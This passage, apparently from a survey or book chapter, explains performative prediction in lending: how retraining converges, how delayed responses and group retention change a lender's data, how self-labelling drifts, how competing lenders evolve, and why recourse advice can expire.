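Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between successive models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. In the example, the steps shrink by a factor of four, from 5 percentage points to 1.25 to 0.31. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, or the loss isn't smooth or strongly convex, retraining may never converge. Perdomo and colleagues describe a population whose outcome is always 1 if the model's parameter is below one-half and always 0 otherwise. A lender that retrains on this population would switch forever between predicting 0 and predicting 1.

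Retraining can converge to a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which it converges to the model with the highest loss on the data that result from using it. Stable and optimal models must be close together, however, if the population is not very sensitive to the model and the loss is strongly convex and doesn't change too fast with the data.

The theory requires only that the population respond smoothly, not that applicants calculate their best response. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) calls the lack of a best-response requirement the theory's main difference from other models of strategic applicants. The human evidence for a smooth response is fairly encouraging, since people's decisions to stay in the loan experiments responded only weakly to their odds. But sensitivity depends on what the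 lender measures. Participants in the Kenyan experiment sent many more texts for very small payments, so a lender that relied on texts could see its data change a lot after every refit.

### Applicants who respond late

In the original theory, using the same model twice produces the same data twice. A bakery's accounts, however, depend on last year's accounts as well as on the lender's present rule. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, therefore let the population carry its past forward:

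$$d_t=\mathrm{Tr}(d_{t-1};\theta_t)$$

Here $d_t$ is the population in round $t$, and the transition map $\mathrm{Tr}$ produces it from the previous population and the current model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as a Markov decision process. The loan game is also a Markov decision process, but in this one the lender makes the choices and the state is the whole population.

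In one simple case, people who have responded to the lender's current rule replace a fixed share of the old population each round. If that share is 30% and the lender keeps its rule, 51% of the population has responded to it after two rounds and 83% after five. A lender that refits after one round learns mostly from people who responded to older rules.

Retraining now converges if $\varepsilon(1+\beta/\gamma)<1$, where $\varepsilon$ also limits how strongly the new population depends on the old one. When $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, $\varepsilon$ must be below 1/2, whereas the original condition allowed any value below 1.

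Brown and colleagues show with an example that the stricter condition is necessary. Suppose the lender predicts a single number, such as the turnover applicants declare, and its best prediction is always the last figure it saw. Each new figure is 1 plus 0.6 times the last figure plus 0.6 times the prediction. Starting from 1, the figures rise to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and they keep growing. If the last figure had no direct effect, they would settle at 2.5.

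A lender can also wait until the population has settled before refitting each model. Brown and colleagues compared the two approaches in a loan simulation based on the records of 18,357 people. They made three copies of this population. The first responded to the current model, the second to the previous one and the third to the one before that. Everyone gamed the score, for example by changing the number of open credit lines.

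At a medium strength of response, the fastest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds if the lender refitted every round, and 2.09% more if it waited for all groups to catch up. After that, the groups' results converged. Waiting required fewer refits but more rounds to reach a stable model. It gave the slow groups no clear advantage, although Brown and colleagues had expected it to.

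The simulated applicants knew the lender's exact model and chose the best response to it, which is much more than the bakery owner can do with a list of refusal reasons. The assumption that responses take time has better support, because the emails about FICO scores took at least a year to have their largest effect.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a lender has no clear way to check in practice how the past affects its current population. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) avoids this problem by letting the data depend in any way on the full history of models.

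### When one group leaves faster

If applicants quit, the lender's data change even though nobody has altered a single feature. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, model this with

$$N_k(t+1)=\pi_k(t)\,N_k(t)+a_k$$

Group $k$ has $N_k(t)$ people in round $t$. A share $\pi_k(t)$ of them stay for the next round, and $a_k$ new people arrive. The retention rate $\pi_k$ depends on how the lender treats the group.

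Suppose groups A and B both start with 100 applicants and gain 100 more each round, but 80% of A and 60% of B stay. In the last column, the lender also refits its rule to whichever group supplies more of its data. For each percentage point that A's share of the pool rises, A's retention rises by 0.2 points and B's falls by 0.2.

| Round | Group A | Group B | B's share, fixed retention | B's share, lender refits |
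|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 180 | 160 | 47% | 47% |
| 3 | 244 | 196 | 45% | 44% |
| 4 | 295 | 218 | 42% | 42% |
| 5 | 336 | 231 | 41% | 40% |
| Long run | 500 | 250 | 33% | 25% |

If a group's retention rate is fixed, its size settles at the number of arrivals per round divided by the share that leaves each round. Refitting the rule widens the gap between the groups' sizes because a lender that minimises its average error gives more weight to the larger group, A. The rule then suits A better and B worse, so more people in B leave and the next dataset contains even fewer of them. Zhang and colleagues prove that under such feedback, a group whose share has started to fall keeps losing share. In some conditions, the gap widens even faster if the people the rule treats worse work harder to change their features.

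A fairness rule can prevent this only if it equalises whatever makes people leave. Suppose 70% of group A and 30% of group B would repay, and the lender can tell exactly who. If it approves exactly those people, it makes no errors in either group but refuses 30% of A and 70% of B. If it instead approves 60% of each group, the refusal rates are equal, but it wrongly refuses 10% of A and wrongly approves 30% of B.

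If errors drive applicants away, equalising the groups' error rates preserves their shares of the pool, but equalising their approval rates doesn't. The reverse holds if refusals drive applicants away. In Zhang and colleagues' main simulations, where people left because of errors, only equalising error rates kept the groups' shares in line with their shares of new arrivals. Equal approval rates or a common cut-off left a very unbalanced pool.

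It is hard to believe that loan applicants leave because the lender makes errors, since someone wrongly approved has little reason to leave. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) also makes a group's share depend on how accurate the model is for that group. But Couto and colleagues point out about this kind of model that an unqualified applicant gains from an inaccurate lender.

The 2022 loan experiments suggest that people respond mainly to their own chance of approval. Average retention in those experiments is consistent with 3.6% of applicants leaving each round at a 70% approval rate and 8.4% leaving at a 30% rate. With those exit rates, the error-free policy would reduce group B to 30% of the pool even if both groups arrived in equal numbers. Equal approval rates would preserve the groups' shares, although people with low scores in both groups would still leave sooner than those with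 high scores.

But equal approval rates can hurt a group in another way. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which a rule that looked fair led a lender to approve more people who then defaulted, and the defaults lowered their group's future credit scores. So a lender could make B's records worse even if it keeps B in its data.

### Learning from its own decisions

A lender that doesn't know some applicants' outcomes can use its model's predictions instead. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, study what happens when the lender trains its next model on these predictions. In each round, applicants respond to the previous model by improving their actual qualifications. The lender adds them to its training data, labelling them qualified if the model accepted them and unqualified if it refused them. It also adds a few people whom human experts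 have assessed.

In a small example from the paper, the training data start with two qualified and two unqualified people. Four applicants then improve until the model accepts them all, though only three are actually qualified. The lender records all four as qualified and adds one qualified and one unqualified person from the experts. Seven of its ten records are then labeled qualified, up from half, so the next model accepts applicants more readily.

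Xie and Zhang prove that the acceptance rate rises in every round. If the experts assess few enough people, the lender ends up accepting everyone. In simulations with 100 expert assessments for every 2,000 model labels, acceptance came close to 100% on several datasets. The share of applicants who were actually qualified could fall after the first response, because a more generous rule gave people less reason to improve.

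One remedy is to make the labels reflect the model's uncertainty. If the model gives an applicant a 60% chance of being qualified, the lender labels her as qualified with 60% probability instead of always doing so. This stabilises the process, but any bias in the experts' assessments stays in the data.

A lender that waited for repayments would notice the defaults long before it approved everyone, so the danger is greater if it retrains before loans come due. The proof also assumes that applicants know the last model and respond to it perfectly, although simulations gave similar results when applicants slightly misjudged the model. Real applicants improve much less readily than participants in the loan game did, which would slow the drift.

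### Lenders that compete

In Couto and colleagues' model, both lenders and borrowers change by copying what has worked for others. Good borrowers can repay from the start, and bad ones can repay only if they improve. Moderate lenders approve all good borrowers, while strict lenders approve a good borrower only if she has paid to raise her score further.

A loan is worth 50 to a borrower, and improving costs 5 while faking costs 1. A lender gains 10 from a loan that the borrower repays and loses 50 on a default. With equal numbers of good and bad borrowers, the outcome depends on what lenders can detect and what they tell applicants.

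| Setting | Usual outcome |
|---|---|
| Moderate lenders can't detect faking | Strict lenders take over, good borrowers pay extra, and bad ones fake and get refused |
| Moderate lenders can detect faking | Moderate lenders take over, good borrowers pay nothing extra, and bad ones improve |
| Only strict lenders detect faking, but they tell refused borrowers how to improve and then accept them | Both kinds of lender survive, good borrowers pay extra, and bad ones improve |

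With advice, the market can also cycle. When most lenders are moderate, bad borrowers start faking. Lenders become stricter in response, so bad borrowers go back to improving, and lenders can then become moderate again.

Moderate lenders that can't detect faking can survive if their gains from good borrowers outweigh their losses on bad ones, which here requires more than 83% of borrowers to be good. In one such market, with 85% good borrowers and a gain of 20 per repaid loan, 30% of the starting points led to moderate lenders that approved fakers. This rose to 52% when lenders adapted five times as fast. Fast lenders all become moderate before good borrowers have started paying to satisfy strict ones, and then keep approving fakers. Couto and colleagues contrast this with a 2021 model by Zrnic and colleagues, in which a single decision-maker reduced the risk for both sides by updating faster.

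A follow-up paper, *Population size effects on strategic classification dynamics* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2026), compares markets with 100 and 10 lenders. Even when moderate lenders could detect all faking, the market with 10 lenders spent about 14% of the time in the state where strict lenders make good borrowers pay extra. In a small group, a chance switch by one lender spreads more easily to all the others.

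These results depend on borrowers copying one another, which the loan experiments did not test. Participants saw how often the lender approved others, but not whether those people had tried to improve or what they had earned. The model also leaves out quitting, which many refused applicants on Renrendai chose to do.

### Advice that expires

Algorithmic recourse is advice that tells a refused applicant what to change to get approved. Most methods look for the easiest change that would meet the lender's current rule. *Setting the Right Expectations* (Fonseca, Bell and colleagues, 2023) describes an applicant whose score is 50 points too low. She may need six months to a year to raise it, and by then 50 points may no longer be enough.

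Competition alone can cause this. Suppose a lender has four loans for ten bakery owners and gives them to those scoring 90, 80, 75 and 70. It tells the other six to reach 70, and they all raise their scores to exactly that. In the next round, four new owners apply with the same scores as the earlier winners. Three loans go to those with 90, 80 and 75, and seven owners tie for the last one, so each of the six who followed the advice has a one-in-seven chance of a loan.

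Fonseca and colleagues simulated a lender of this kind over 50 rounds. Approved applicants left, rejected applicants could improve and return, and newcomers joined. They measured how often people who acted on the advice were then approved. Across nine versions of the simulation, which varied conditions such as the number of newcomers and applicants' willingness to adapt, the advice was rarely reliable.

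Zhang and colleagues' retention model also allows the opposite case, in which approved applicants stay and refused ones leave. Either could be right, depending on the loan. Someone who borrows once for a wedding has no reason to return after an approval, but a bakery owner who needs stock every year does.

A lender could allow for the competition by giving applicants a higher target. In *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, Jabbari (2026) tested this on several datasets, including credit records. Advising people to reach the old cut-off barely helped them more than giving no advice. Higher targets worked more often but required more effort from applicants. If the number of loans is fixed, better advice can't increase total approvals, so each extra applicant who succeeds takes a loan that someone else would have got.

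In one test on German credit data, 31.2% of refused applicants later succeeded if everyone who received advice followed it. If only half followed it, 20.9% succeeded, so two-thirds of the benefit remained at half the total effort. The neglected online course in the credit-builder experiment suggests that partial adoption is more realistic. Real applicants who follow advice may therefore compete less with one another than these models predict, though they still compete with newcomers.

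A lender with a fixed cut-off and no limit on the number of loans avoids this competition, but its advice can still become outdated while an applicant spends months reducing her debts. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) cites inflation, seasonal changes in interest rates and updates to the lender's model as possible causes.

The advice can also stop working because applicants follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) calls advice performatively valid if people who follow it still get approved after the lender has refitted its model to their changed records. Advice to keep tidy monthly accounts would fail this test if the accounts predict repayment only because careful owners keep them. Once careless owners keep them too, the accounts predict repayment less well, and a refitted model will give them less weight. Advice that makes people more likely to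 repay is less likely to have this problem, because their repayments support the original rule.

In the loan game, a higher credit level always brought the promised increase in approval rate, so the experiments can't show how people react when they follow advice and it doesn't help. An owner who has spent a year reaching her target and is then refused might reasonably conclude that improving doesn't work. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) proposes advice meant to stay valid for a set period, so that people can take their time before reapplying. To guarantee this, a lender with a fixed number of loans would have to reserve some for returning applicants, which would make it harder for newcomers to get one.
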